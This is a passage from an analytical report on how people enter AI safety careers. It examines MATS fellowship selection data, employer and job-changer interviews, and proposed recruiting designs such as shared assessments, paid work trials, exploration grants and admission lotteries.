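Coefficient Giving's survey left out the people whom programmes had rejected, but MATS keeps records of them. MATS (2026) is an unsigned set of 31 short analyses, dated 10 May 2026, of how the fellowship chooses its fellows. One analysis mentions a "Sanyu-side" labelling step, so the most likely author is the Sanyu who, according to MATS's staff page, runs the application process. The notes on method also mention a CLAUDE.md file, where users of Anthropic's coding tool keep their instructions, so Claude probably did some of the work. That might explain why several written summaries contradict their own tables, which are more reliable where the two differ.

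### 2,203 applicants and 126 offers

In the summer 2026 MATS round, applicants described their background and picked one or more research tracks. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short and scored the rest. Those who got through applied to particular mentors, who interviewed some of them or gave them work tests, then ranked the ones they wanted. *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers.

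| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 40% |
| Got an interview, work test or similar | 519 | 65% |
| Won a place on a mentor's list | 189 | 36% |
| Got an offer | 126 | 67% |

The five rates multiply to 5.7%, as in the funnel calculation. In MATS's description of the process, only about 600 people reach the mentors. Much of the difference is probably people who reached them by other routes, including 133 whom MATS added because the language model had recommended them for particular mentors.

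Most applicants chose the empirical track. Their overall score was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

MATS first multiplied the research mark by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentors' work, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.60 if it was distant. A hypothetical physicist with 4 out of 4 for research and 3 for each of the other marks would score 3.5 with directly relevant experience and 2.7 with distant experience. The discount therefore lowers this applicant's score by 0.8 points on a four-point scale for making a lateral move, though it may be fair, since a newcomer has only ten weeks to become useful.

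### How well the scores worked

MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that in a random pair of empirical-track applicants, one whom a mentor ranked and one whom nobody ranked, the ranked applicant has the higher score 82% of the time. A useless score would give 50%. The 82% is partly circular, because most low scorers never reached a mentor who could rank them. Among applicants who did reach the mentors, the figure is 68%.

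The scores are still useful, since mentors ranked 29% of applicants whose scores were in the top fifth, 8% of those in the next fifth, and 3% or fewer of those in each lower fifth.

Mentors can choose badly, though, so fellows' performance during the programme is a better test. Mentors rate their fellows, and MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* checks how well application data predicted those ratings in three earlier cohorts. R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the application data account for.

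| Cohort | Fellows | R² | R² that meaningless data would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 0.08 | about 0.09 |
| 8 | 67 | 0.34 | about 0.14 |
| 9 | 55 | 0.26 | about 0.17 |

MATS's summary puts the share below 25% in every cohort, which is wrong for two of the three. The raw figures also overstate how well the applications predicted the ratings, because with so few fellows any set of data will partly fit the ratings by chance. Data unrelated to the ratings would give, on average, an R² equal to the number of items divided by one less than the number of fellows. The last column assumes five items for cohort 7 and nine for the others, as MATS's list of the data suggests. On that assumption, the applications predicted nothing for cohort 7 but did contain real information for cohort 8.

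MATS concludes that selection from applications is "fundamentally noisy". Corrected for luck, the cohort 8 figure corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.5 and the cohort 9 figure to about 0.34. These correlations, like the 0.4 that Bright quoted for job performance, are too weak to decide between two good applicants but useful for choosing 126 people from 2,203.

The ratings are a weak measure. Mentors mark four separate qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall impression accounts for 60–69% of the variation. Mentors also have a reason to think well of these fellows, because they picked them.

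### Why a useful test can look useless

Applicants to cohorts 7, 8 and 9 took a CodeSignal coding test. Successful applicants outscored unsuccessful ones 70–78% of the time. Among those who got in, however, scores correlated with mentors' ratings at only −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* treats this as significant evidence against using the test for selection.

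The difficulty is range restriction. If a programme uses a test to admit people, few of those who did badly are left to compare with the rest, so the test predicts less among the people admitted than it would among all applicants. For a programme that admits on the test alone,

correlation among those admitted = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where *r* is the correlation among all applicants, and *u* is the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among everybody. Suppose *r* is 0.4 and the programme takes the top 10%. If the scores follow a bell curve, *u* is about 0.41, and the correlation drops to 0.18. A single cohort of 60 or 70 fellows could easily show zero when the truth is 0.18.

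All three cohorts together could not easily do so. Their pooled correlation is about −0.09, with a margin of error of ±0.14. So this simple kind of range restriction can't explain the result if the test is that good.

But MATS didn't admit people on the test alone, and mixing it with other evidence can hide its value more thoroughly. Imagine four equally large groups of applicants, who would earn these ratings if a programme admitted all of them:

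| | Strong researchers | Weak researchers |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong coders** | 9 | 6 |
| **Weak coders** | 8 | 5 |

In this example, being good at coding helps everyone by one point, and strong coders average 7.5 against 6.5 for weak ones. If the programme admits only people who are strong at coding, research or both, the strong coders still average 7.5, but the weak coders who get in are all strong researchers, and they average 8. Among the fellows, strong coders therefore seem to do slightly worse than weak ones.

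MATS's figures are therefore consistent with a test that is either useless or modestly useful. To find out which, MATS would have to admit some people regardless of their scores. It came close in summer 2026, when it sent mentors 14 of the best coders who had missed the overall cut. Mentors ranked five of them and none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced normally. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* calls this clear added value, but the coders' overall scores averaged 2.55, compared with 0.06 for the other group. Mentors ranked 19% of all empirical-track applicants who reached them. At that rate, they would rank five or more out of 14 by chance about one time in ten.

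The May analysis recommended dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. MATS's winter 2027 round still included a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for empirical applicants who reached that stage.

In summer 2026, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't, according to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. They ranked applicants with a referee from an industry other than AI less often than those without one (4.4% against 9.2%). But in MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, which covers cohort 9, having an AI safety referee didn't improve predictions of fellows' ratings once reviewers' scores were included. Range restriction applies here too, so references may be more predictive than this result suggests. Still, MATS has no good evidence that people the field already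 knows go on to do better work.

### Second attempts and sideways moves

About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. Of the 188 ranked people whose history MATS knew, 86 (46%) had applied before, and a funnel for an earlier round would have counted nearly all of those 86 as losses.

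People who reapplied to MATS may have improved, or learned how to fill in the form. As with scientists who reapply for grants, people may also come back when their work has gone well. MATS didn't record which round they had tried before or how far they got, so it can't separate these explanations. The figures also don't give a return rate, since they leave out everyone who never reapplied.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind trains and selects his own fellows alongside the main process, without relying on its application scores. Of his trainees, 23 had also applied through the main process, where nine passed the scoring stage and 14 failed. Mentors ranked five of the nine and eight of the 14, nearly the same proportion. Some of those rankings were probably Nanda's own, which would mean that a mentor who had seen the applicants work wanted those who failed the scoring stage about as often as those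 who passed.

MATS's staff include a former US diplomat, a marine scientist and a data analyst who spent seven years with a baseball team. One research manager discovered AI safety through 80,000 Hours, left a physics PhD in early 2018 to become a software engineer, and took a first AI safety course in 2024. The security lead interned at an AI safety institute in 2013 and then spent over a decade in cybersecurity training. Both returned to AI safety after six years or more, though a staff page lists only the people who came back. Newcomers occasionally get in directly. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how its writer, who had no machine-learning experience to put on a résumé, won a place with an OpenAI safety team for autumn 2026.

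### What alumni think they gained

In a third-quarter 2025 survey with 123 respondents, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. They mentioned better research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. The written summary contradicts these counts by presenting connections and résumé as the main benefits and placing skill further down.

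The order bears on the previous section's open question of whether programmes mainly teach people or mainly introduce them to each other. Teaching is slightly ahead of any other single answer, but connections and references, if counted together as contacts, have 45 mentions, some perhaps from the same people. Successful alumni were also more likely to respond to the survey. In every cohort at least 83% of respondents had worked at an AI safety organisation, whereas MATS says that 75% of all its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field.

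### What employers want to see

At the end of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The main shortage they described was of senior people who can supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors, so organisations prefer recruits who need little supervision, and a bad hire would do them serious harm. Internal headcount rules also stopped some larger organisations from hiring people they had room for.

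Employers gave the most weight to their own experience of working with a candidate, or that of a colleague they trusted, ahead of credentials, interviews and publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little because professors routinely call their students brilliant. Even a three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether someone could work without close supervision.

AI tools seemed to be making this worse for juniors. Interviewees found that experienced engineers spot and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it. The interviewees expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years.

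Teichman's report synthesises impressions and gives no counts. MATS also chose whom to ask, and it stands to benefit from the report's conclusion that fellowships are a crucial route to being hired. But the account fits well with both Nanda's trainees and the advantage that applicants with AI safety referees have.

Granovetter valued acquaintances because they pass on news of vacancies. AI safety vacancies are mostly public, and candidates instead lack someone who can vouch for their work. That takes a close colleague rather than someone they met once at a conference, which favours strong ties and people already in the field.

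### Eighteen people trying to get in

In 2026 interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were trying to move into AI safety (transitioners) and seven organisation leaders and talent practitioners. The transitioners averaged 15 years' experience, in fields such as law, government and healthcare. Thirteen of them called the move the most complicated career change they had attempted. Most of the transitioners had responded to an earlier article about the same problem, so the group probably overrepresents frustrated people.

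Employers described being overwhelmed by applications, and one received 670 for a single post. Reading them all would take under six hours at 30 seconds each, the time one interviewee reported, or about 56 hours at five minutes each. AI-written applications made the job harder, and some candidates couldn't discuss the experience on their own résumés. Yet one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage.

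One senior candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Another reached the final interview after weeks of tests and found that the interviewer didn't know their earlier work. Nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for, and three organisations admitted having trouble assessing experience from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side described checking candidates' values by asking about things such as events attended and programmes completed, a check that a hospital manager with 20 years' experience could fail despite caring a great deal about AI risk.

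At one organisation, candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. This is a single anecdote, but it agrees with MATS's finding that paper records predict only part of how people perform.

At least three of the 18 had left secure, well-paid jobs. Most had put in hundreds of hours. Seven eventually felt that carrying on was unsustainable. Five had started building something of their own, such as a consultancy, and three more were thinking about it. Krumboltz might count those projects as flexibility. They could equally be what people do when nobody will hire them, and the interviews don't cover how the projects turned out.

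Applying for fellowships also takes time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) records 22 hours on one unsuccessful MATS application: four on the general form, 13 on questions for particular mentors and five on tests. If the 678 people who reached the mentors without getting an offer in summer 2026 had each spent that long, the total would be about 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. Some of that work could be reused. The same applicant recommends polishing the MATS answers because other fellowships ask similar questions.

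### A field that trains researchers

In 2025 Chris Clay argued that AI safety's entry routes favour researchers, regardless of what the field needs most. Clay had finished a selective pre-university fellowship and then spent six months applying for others without success. Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, but only three were for people who don't want to do research, and none of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* later counted 15 to 20 programmes for governance and policy alone, but many of those train people to do policy research.

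Clay worried that advocates and managers reach their jobs by first winning a research place, and so end up working in their second-best skill. Someone too weak at research to win a fellowship might have been outstanding at government work. Clay had no data on this, but the weaker the correlation between research ability and advocacy ability, the more good advocates a research test will screen out.

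A hiring manager disagreed, and would rather promote a former researcher than hire an experienced manager with no technical background. In this person's experience, people can learn management on the job but not the technical understanding needed to set priorities. But the manager had also hired four people who looked less committed on paper, and thought that someone reading their applications without knowing what made them stand out would plausibly have passed over two or three of them.

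MATS's figures offer Clay some support. In summer 2026 it made offers to 6.4% of applicants who chose the empirical track and 3.8% of those who chose policy and strategy, though they could choose several tracks and be counted in both figures. MATS has since broadened, opening a track for founders and fieldbuilders in autumn 2026 and moving to three cohorts a year.

### A queue or a closed door

Much of this happens because there are far more applicants than places. Pivotal, another research fellowship, accepts about 3% of applicants and estimates that similar programmes accept 1–5%. MATS reports a rate of 4–7%. At those rates, programmes would turn away good people whichever theory of careers they followed. In summer 2026, 63 people whom MATS's mentors had ranked went on a waiting list, and 63 more places would have been enough to admit them all.

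The acceptance rates also make the pool of applicants look larger than it is, because someone who applies to five fellowships counts as five applicants. If each fellowship accepted 3% of its applicants and the decisions were independent, that person would have a 14% chance of at least one offer. In practice, the chance is higher for strong applicants and lower for weak ones.

Even the high share of returning applicants is partly a result of the shortage of places. With twice as many places, some of those people would have got in the first time and gone through the career stages in order. Their histories are therefore weak evidence of how careers would run if places were plentiful.

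Transitioners and employers both described jobs that stayed empty for months while hundreds of people applied. A shortage of places doesn't explain these vacancies. Perhaps none of the applicants could do the work, or perhaps some could and the employers couldn't tell. The lower weight given to distant research, the questions about events attended and the unlikely candidate's success in the work trial all suggest that, in at least some cases, employers failed to recognise capable applicants. This evidence supports Inkson and the other critics of the boundaryless career more than its inventors. People do try to move sideways into AI safety, but they find that a boundary remains and that the skills and reputation they built elsewhere don't count for much.

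## Recruiting and support designs that do not rely on stages

When experienced people try to move into AI safety, each employer must judge how much their earlier experience should count, usually from a form and a résumé. Several recruiting designs give outsiders another way to show what they can do, without first completing a course and a fellowship. Others provide funding or advice while people find out where they fit. Nearly all these designs still involve selection, but they don't require everyone to take the same steps in the same order.

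Only one of these designs, the small trial, comes directly from career theory. Krumboltz, Pryor and Bright recommended small trials because they thought long career plans seldom survive. The sponsors of the other programmes justify them by speed, cost or hiring risk and don't mention career theory, so any link to it is an inference from how the programmes work.

### One assessment for many employers

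Inkson and the other critics of the boundaryless career pointed out that employers maintain many of the boundaries between careers. With a shared assessment, a newcomer would have to cross such a boundary only once instead of at every organisation. One person interviewed in 2026 about entering AI safety suggested as a model the Presidential Management Fellows programme (PMF), which until 2025 brought people with advanced degrees in any subject into the US civil service.

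Applicants to the Presidential Management Fellows (PMF) Program took an online assessment, and those who did well had a structured interview. Those who passed became finalists, and any participating agency could hire them. Fellows then worked full time for two years on full pay, with a mentor, 160 hours of training and at least four months in a different office. The program's *PMF Class of 2024 Finalists Information Session* (2024) reports that 7,193 people applied and 825 became finalists.

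After passing, finalists had 12 months to find a job at an agency, and over the previous ten years only 55–60% of them had been appointed. At that rate, the 2024 class would have produced about 475 fellows, or 6.6% of applicants, close to the 5.7% of applicants who got MATS offers in summer 2026. Of the fellows who asked to stay on after their two years, 99.3% did. This was good for the fellows, but it means the two years hardly worked as a test of fit, unless unsuitable fellows left early or never asked to stay.

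Agencies paid for the programme through a one-time fee for each fellow they hired. In 2018 the fee was $7,000, which according to the PMF Program covered recruitment, assessment, selection and two years of leadership training. With 475 placements, the fees would come to about $3.3 million a year, or $460 per applicant. The PMF Program's *Find Candidates* describes an office that had to recover its full costs. Its income therefore depended on agencies continuing to hire. A similar office for AI safety would probably need a grant to get through a year with little hiring.

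A shared assessment can also save employers a lot of work. If ten organisations each receive applications from the same 400 people and spend half an hour on each, they spend 2,000 hours altogether. One shared panel could spend two hours on each person and finish in 800.

A shared list also concentrates mistakes. If five employers each wrongly reject a good candidate 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all five will reject her only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If they all rely on one test with the same error rate, all five will reject her 60% of the time. Employers who look for the same community background already make correlated mistakes, so her present risk is somewhere in between. A shared list is therefore safest as an additional route to being hired, with employers still free to hire people who aren't on it.

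Relying on a single programme also makes everyone vulnerable if it closes. PMF Program's *Become a PMF* records that an executive order of 19 February 2025 directed the government to end PMF. OPM, the US government's personnel office, cancelled the announcement of that year's finalists. Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed after Trump killed the federal fellows* (2025) reports that hundreds of existing fellows lost their jobs or went on administrative leave.

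A year later, OPM was using the same mechanism in Tech Force, which fills two-year technology jobs. Candidates pass a technical assessment, a résumé review and a screening interview before agencies see their names (Federal News Network, 2026). FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* reported that the third list brought the total to more than 700 people. By June, agencies could hire from 3,529 candidates through Tech Force and other shared recruitment, 1,829 of them in technology (Kupor, 2026, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*). These figures count people available for hire, and PMF's record suggests that many of them may not get a job.

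The US Digital Corps, a smaller programme for early-career technologists, handles that problem differently. LawAI's *US Tech Force* explains that one agency employs the participants and lends them to other agencies, after asking both sides whom they would like to work with. In AI safety, a well-funded organisation could employ ten experienced operations managers and lend them to small groups that are afraid of making a bad hire.

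None of these government programmes shows that the design works for people with 15 years' experience. PMF took only recent or imminent graduates, and Tech Force is mainly for people early in their careers. An assessment for experienced professionals would have to test them in their own profession. For example, it could give operations managers a paid half-day exercise that two senior managers mark without seeing names. The organisers should end the assessment if employers keep putting listed candidates through their full hiring process, or if most of those candidates are still unhired after a year.

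### Paid work trials

Pryor and Bright's case for small experiments applies to employers as well as job seekers, since a mistake discovered after four weeks does less harm than one discovered after a year. In late 2025, some employers told MATS Research they would like four-week work trials designed only for hiring. They expected to try out four to five times as many candidates as a fellowship does, but to get less finished research.

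Part of that gain comes from shorter trials. A three-month fellowship lasts about 13 weeks, so four-week trials would let a supervisor see about three times as many people. To see four or five times as many, each supervisor would have to take more people at once, which is difficult when supervisors are already scarce.

The same employers often found three months too short to judge a researcher's independence. A four-week trial can show whether someone finishes tasks, writes clearly and takes correction, but not whether they can keep choosing good research questions for years. Short trials should therefore suit jobs in operations, engineering and communications better than jobs leading research.

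Suppose a trial costs $1,500 a week in pay and takes three hours a week of a supervisor's time. A four-week trial then costs $6,000 and takes 12 hours. If one candidate in four is good enough, an employer who tries people one after another and hires the first good one will need four trials on average, which cost $24,000 and take 48 hours. An employer who tries 12 people and picks the best spends $72,000 and 144 hours. One of the 2026 interviewees recommended the first method, having seen technology companies make an offer to the first person who met every requirement. The second method makes sense only if the best candidate is likely to be much better than one who is good enough.

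Many people with jobs and children can't take four weeks off, and in-person trials are hard for anyone who needs a visa. More of these people could do a paid task that takes two evenings, though the employer would learn less from it. An employer can test whether trials work by comparing each trial rating with a second manager's opinion of the hire a year later. If the ratings don't predict that opinion at all, the trials cost more than an interview without helping the employer choose better. Four-week trials of this kind have no published results yet.

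### References that other employers can read

DeFillippi and Arthur thought people needed a reputation they could take from job to job. In AI safety, employers learn about a candidate's reputation mostly through private conversations, which helps candidates whose former supervisors know the next employer. The employers MATS interviewed suggested that mentors give each fellow a standard written evaluation to take with them, rating their research taste (the ability to recognise which questions are worth working on), speed, communication and independence.

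MATS's mentors already rate four qualities, but their marks mostly reflect one overall impression, and a new form with four boxes could have the same problem. Asking for evidence would help. Another employer would learn more about someone's independence from "She found the error in our evaluation script in week three without being asked" than from a mark of 4 out of 5.

Marks also need context, because some mentors are generous. If a mentor has given nine of her last ten fellows full marks, another full mark means little. The form could show how she rated earlier fellows, or ask her to rank the new fellow among everyone she has supervised.

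Writing the references would take mentors little time, 126 hours for 126 fellows at an hour each. The bigger problem is that a fellow who clashed with one mentor would carry a bad reference to every employer in a small field. Fellows should be able to read their reference, add a reply and choose whether to share it, though mentors will then be less frank.

This design mostly helps people who have already got into a fellowship. To help outsiders, organisations would have to accept the same form from a hospital director or a head of bank security. After a year, they could judge whether the references were worth collecting by comparing them with how people performed under managers who had never seen them. They could stop sooner if almost everyone gets top marks, because the references would then be little help in choosing between candidates.

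### Events and visits that mix distant networks

Granovetter's theory suggests introducing people whose contacts don't overlap, and the Harvard experiment on arranged meetings suggests they should also have some work in common. An event could, for example, bring together 20 bank security engineers and 20 people who protect AI models from theft, which makes 400 possible pairs across the two groups. In the Harvard experiment, being in the same room raised the rate of joint grant applications by about one percentage point among people in the same clinical area. At that rate, the event would produce about four extra collaborations, or one per $5,000 if it cost $20,000. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from grant applications at a medical school, and a collaboration may not lead to a job.

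Asya Bergal suggests that events may also work by introducing people to others at the same point in their careers. People who have only read about AI risk online often think about it abstractly, and these meetings may make them treat a change of job as a real possibility. If so, meeting an employer would matter less for guests than meeting someone like themselves who was about to change jobs.

Funders already pay for visits of this kind. Coefficient Giving arranged for one grant recipient to spend a week at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley where several AI safety organisations have offices. BlueDot pays for conference travel, venues and local meetups. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* suggests sending AI safety speakers to other professions' conferences and holding new conferences for mid-career professionals. Both would reach people who would never apply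 to an AI safety event.

Organisers usually judge events by how much guests enjoyed them or how many new contacts they report. When more suitable people apply than the venue can hold, organisers could run a better test by drawing lots for the last 30 places and comparing, a year later, how often winners and losers had changed what they work on. Equal rates would suggest that the event had little effect on that choice.

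### Grants without a fixed outcome

An exploration grant moves some of the risk of leaving a secure job from the recipient to the funder. It also lets the recipient follow up on the chance events that Krumboltz wanted people to notice.

BlueDot Impact runs two such schemes. The terms in the table come from its *Rapid Grants* and *Career Transition Grants*, and the averages are calculated from the totals.

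| | Rapid Grants | Career Transition Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to $20,000 | $20,000 to $200,000 |
| Time to apply | About 15 minutes | About 45 minutes |
| Time to a decision | About 5 days | About 2 weeks |
| Awarded so far | $4.3 million in 1,362 grants | $5.3 million in 84 grants |
| Average grant | About $3,200 | About $63,000 |

BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants began as a way to pay for computing. The first 77 grants averaged about $650, according to *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, and most went to people running experiments on AI models. BlueDot then widened the scheme because it thought some of its best grants had been bets on a person rather than a project. People can now ask for a grant to fund time to explore something new.

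The larger grants require full-time work, evidence that the applicant has already taken first steps, and weekly updates. Applicants don't need a fixed career plan, but they need a serious idea and a way to test it. BlueDot expects plans to change and holds regular check-ins to decide whether the recipient should continue, change direction or narrow the plan. Recipients who find a full-time job return the unspent money to BlueDot.

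Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* also covers exploration periods, along with degrees and unpaid internships. One example applicant is a management consultant who wants three months to explore ways of using the same skills to reduce catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving aims to review proposals within six weeks. In May 2026 it began assessing applications jointly with BlueDot for a period, while still making the final decisions itself.

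Flexible grant terms allowed Bryce Cai to change his plans. He had studied chemistry and mathematics and co-founded a biology software company before a period of poor health made him rethink his career. The grant covered three to six months, which he planned to spend working through introductory AI safety projects. He dropped that plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship. He built a test of how well AI agents can use biological software to design proteins, and SecureBio hired him full time. He estimates that without the grant his move would have taken several months longer.

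The same programme also funded Alexandra Souly, whose career was much more orderly. She took a BlueDot course while working at Microsoft, left to do a master's degree, interned at a research centre and joined the UK's AI Security Institute. Flexible funding can therefore support people on a conventional route as easily as those who leave it. Coefficient Giving describes four recipients, all of whom ended up in relevant work, but doesn't say how many others did not.

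Evaluating the grants requires estimating how many recipients would get AI safety jobs without them, as well as how many get jobs with them. If half of the 84 people with Career Transition Grants get AI safety jobs, but 30% of the 84 would have got one anyway, the grants produced about 17 extra careers, not 42, at a cost of around $315,000 each instead of $126,000. Cai's account suggests that an earlier start may often be the main benefit, so a fair evaluation would also count how many months sooner recipients started. If people who narrowly missed a grant enter the field just as often and just as soon, the grants had no effect on recruitment.

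A commenter on Bergal's post proposed insurance for people who leave research or policy jobs to recruit and train others. Anyone who tried, failed and couldn't find another decent job would receive $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. The maximum cost would be $120,000 to $300,000 a person, but someone who found work after four months would cost only $8,000 to $20,000. The commenter expected most people to find work that quickly. If so, the insurance would be cheap and would remove a fear that stops people from trying. Otherwise, the fear is reasonable and the funder would have to pay more.

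### Advice built on small trials

Krumboltz, Pryor and Bright would start career planning with the next thing a person could try, rather than choosing a job and working back through the qualifications it requires, as is conventional. In practice, an adviser and client name the biggest uncertainty, choose the test of it that takes the least time and money, set a date, and agree in advance what result would make the client stop.

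Suppose a hospital manager thinks she might run operations at an AI safety organisation. In the first week she talks to two people who do that job. She then takes BlueDot's free two-hour introduction and, if she is still interested, uses a week of holiday for its intensive five-day course. After that she offers to rewrite one small organisation's emergency plan for a modest fee. If she dislikes the work, or nobody wants the plan, she has lost a week's holiday and a few weekends but still has her job.

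Small trials save money only if they are informative, and an adviser who wants people to fail quickly has to be careful not to discourage those who would succeed. For example, if ten people each spent six months and $40,000 trying to enter the field and only two succeeded, they would spend $400,000 in total, or $200,000 per success. If each did a $500 trial first, and four of the eight who would have failed stopped there while the two who would succeed continued, the total would fall to $245,000, or $122,500 per success. But if the trial also discouraged one of those two, the group would spend $205,000 for a single success, which is more than the cost per success without a trial.

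Some doubts, such as whether someone can manage 30 people or wait a year for a security clearance, can't be tested with a weekend project. For these, talking to people who have done the job may be the most an adviser can arrange.

The Australian trial of chaos-based counselling didn't track whether participants later found jobs. In AI safety, the closest equivalent to this kind of advice is BlueDot's check-ins with grant recipients, but these come with a large grant, so it is hard to tell whether the advice or the money helped. A service that offers only advice would be easier to test. It could assign half its clients to small trials and half to an ordinary career plan, then count after a year how many had changed jobs, how many had sensibly decided not to, and how much each had spent.

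### After a rejection

Applicants who narrowly missed funding in the Dutch grant competition applied again less often than those who narrowly won it. Contacting rejected applicants is meant to close that gap by getting more of them to reapply.

The experience of the mid-career grantmaker who took a BlueDot course only after being rejected by Coefficient Giving shows what contact involves. The funder sent a detailed, friendly message with feedback but didn't say where to learn more. The useful links came from a former classmate on the funder's staff, who kept in touch afterwards. The applicant says they would have been very unlikely to go any further without that contact. Most applicants don't have a classmate on the staff. Some organisations now put such links in their rejection letters, which takes almost no effort.

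Personal feedback takes more time. Ten minutes for each of the 2,077 people who applied to MATS in summer 2026 and didn't get an offer would take about 346 hours. At least one AI safety organisation has instead tried writing one message to everyone rejected at the same stage, explaining the most common reasons, which might take a few hours in total. Applicants won't learn what was wrong with their own applications, but the message can help distinguish those who lacked a skill from those who lost to somebody slightly better.

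Encouragement can also do harm. A warm letter could persuade an already exhausted transitioner to spend another year on something that won't work. Programmes should tell applicants how close they came and what share of people in that position later get in, even if it is only 2%.

MATS could run a simple test of better letters by sending half of its rejected applicants the usual letter and the other half a letter that includes their approximate rank. If including the rank raised the share who reapply from 25% to 35% (both figures are invented), about 330 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. In summer 2026, 678 people reached mentors without getting an offer, so one round would provide enough people. MATS should also check whether the extra applicants do well, because if nearly all of them fail again, the letter will only have taken up more of their time.

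Organisations could keep in touch with people who leave, and a short message every year or two would be enough. The overview of AI safety's talent pipelines suggests a database of former members of student groups. Someone who went into hospital management at 23 may by 38 be the operations director an organisation needs.

### Following everyone who applied

All of these designs need evidence about what happens to the people who don't get in. BlueDot asks its grant recipients for a final report and may follow up later, but this covers only people it paid. Comparing them with rejected applicants requires a list of everyone who applied in a given round, with their scores and permission to contact them again.

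Tracing applicants is feasible. At 15 minutes a person, looking up all 2,203 applicants to one MATS round would take about 550 hours. A random sample of 400 would take 100 hours and estimate the share working in AI safety to within about five percentage points. Programmes could check public job profiles first and survey only the people whose jobs they can't find that way, because people who have left the field are less likely to answer a survey.

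The follow-up should record when someone entered, how they found the job and whether they had applied again. It should also ask people who work elsewhere whether they are glad they do, so that good decisions to leave don't count as failures.

### Drawing lots near the cut-off

Tracing people's later careers can't, by itself, separate a programme's effect from its selection of strong applicants. Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cut-off can, but it uses only a few people in each round. A lottery can use more. The programme admits the applicants it is sure about, turns down those it is sure can't do the work, and chooses among the rest at random.

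MATS made 126 offers in summer 2026 and put 63 more people on a waiting list. It could instead have given places to its 63 strongest candidates and drawn lots among the remaining 126 people for the other 63 places. Because each of them would have had an even chance, any later difference between winners and losers would be due to the fellowship or to luck. With 63 people in each group, the programme would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 75% in the share who later work in AI safety. Detecting a smaller rise, from 60% to 75%, would take about 150 people in each group, and three such rounds would supply 189 in each group.

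Mentors would object that they had chosen their fellows for good reasons, and some would be right. A mentor who needs a fellow who knows a particular programming language can't take whoever wins a draw. The programme could instead ask each mentor to name pairs of candidates they would be equally happy with, then pick one from each pair by coin toss. If selection from applications is as noisy as MATS says, the average quality of fellows should hardly fall.

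Some applicants will dislike having luck decide their future. But luck already plays a large part in close decisions, and a lottery lets a programme truthfully tell the losers that they were good enough. Losers should remain free to apply elsewhere. If many of them get into another fellowship within months, the comparison will measure only what the first programme adds when there are many other ways into the field, which is still useful to a funder.

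### Scale, money and supervisors

Funnels handle large numbers of people cheaply. BlueDot Impact teaches in groups of about eight, with a two-hour discussion each week in its five-week format. A thousand students therefore need 125 groups and 1,250 hours of discussion leaders' time, or 1.25 hours per student. Giving a four-week trial at $6,000 to everyone who applied for PMF in 2024 would have cost $43 million. Any programme with thousands of applicants needs a cheap first screen, but PMF's online assessment shows that it can test ability instead of checking which courses applicants have attended.

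Funders also like funnels because each stage produces a number, but these numbers are less reliable than they look. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates get impactful roles within six months of a course, while 80,000 Hours' figures give a rate of about one in seven among everyone BlueDot has reached. Both can be correct, because not everyone BlueDot reaches finishes a course, and an impactful role needn't be in AI safety.

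Open designs have a worse version of the same problem. If a grant is meant to help someone explore, almost any result can count as a success, much as planned happenstance could explain whatever Tony did. Funders can fix this by deciding, before they pay, what would count as failure for the whole group. For instance, a funder might close a scheme if, after two years, its recipients were no more likely to work in the field than applicants who lost a lottery for the same grants. The funder can then judge the scheme even if individual recipients change their plans freely.

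Assessors are scarce as well. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expected to allocate about $1 billion to AI safety and catastrophic biological risks in 2026, and said its staff were acutely short of capacity. Its capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025 and had 11 people when Bergal wrote about it, or nearly $14 million per person. Staff with that much to allocate can't spend long on a $3,000 grant, so it makes sense for BlueDot to handle small grants with a 15-minute form.

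A shortage of supervisors limits trials, references and fellowships. Grants and advice use less of supervisors' time, but recipients will eventually need someone to review their work. 80,000 Hours notes that the field has few seasoned managers and that experienced staff sometimes manage out of necessity. That is a reason to offer the first work trials to people who can already supervise others, because an organisation that uses every trial on juniors makes the shortage worse. If one new manager frees enough time for four junior researchers, the time saved will soon exceed the 12 hours spent on her trial.

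### Insiders and introductions

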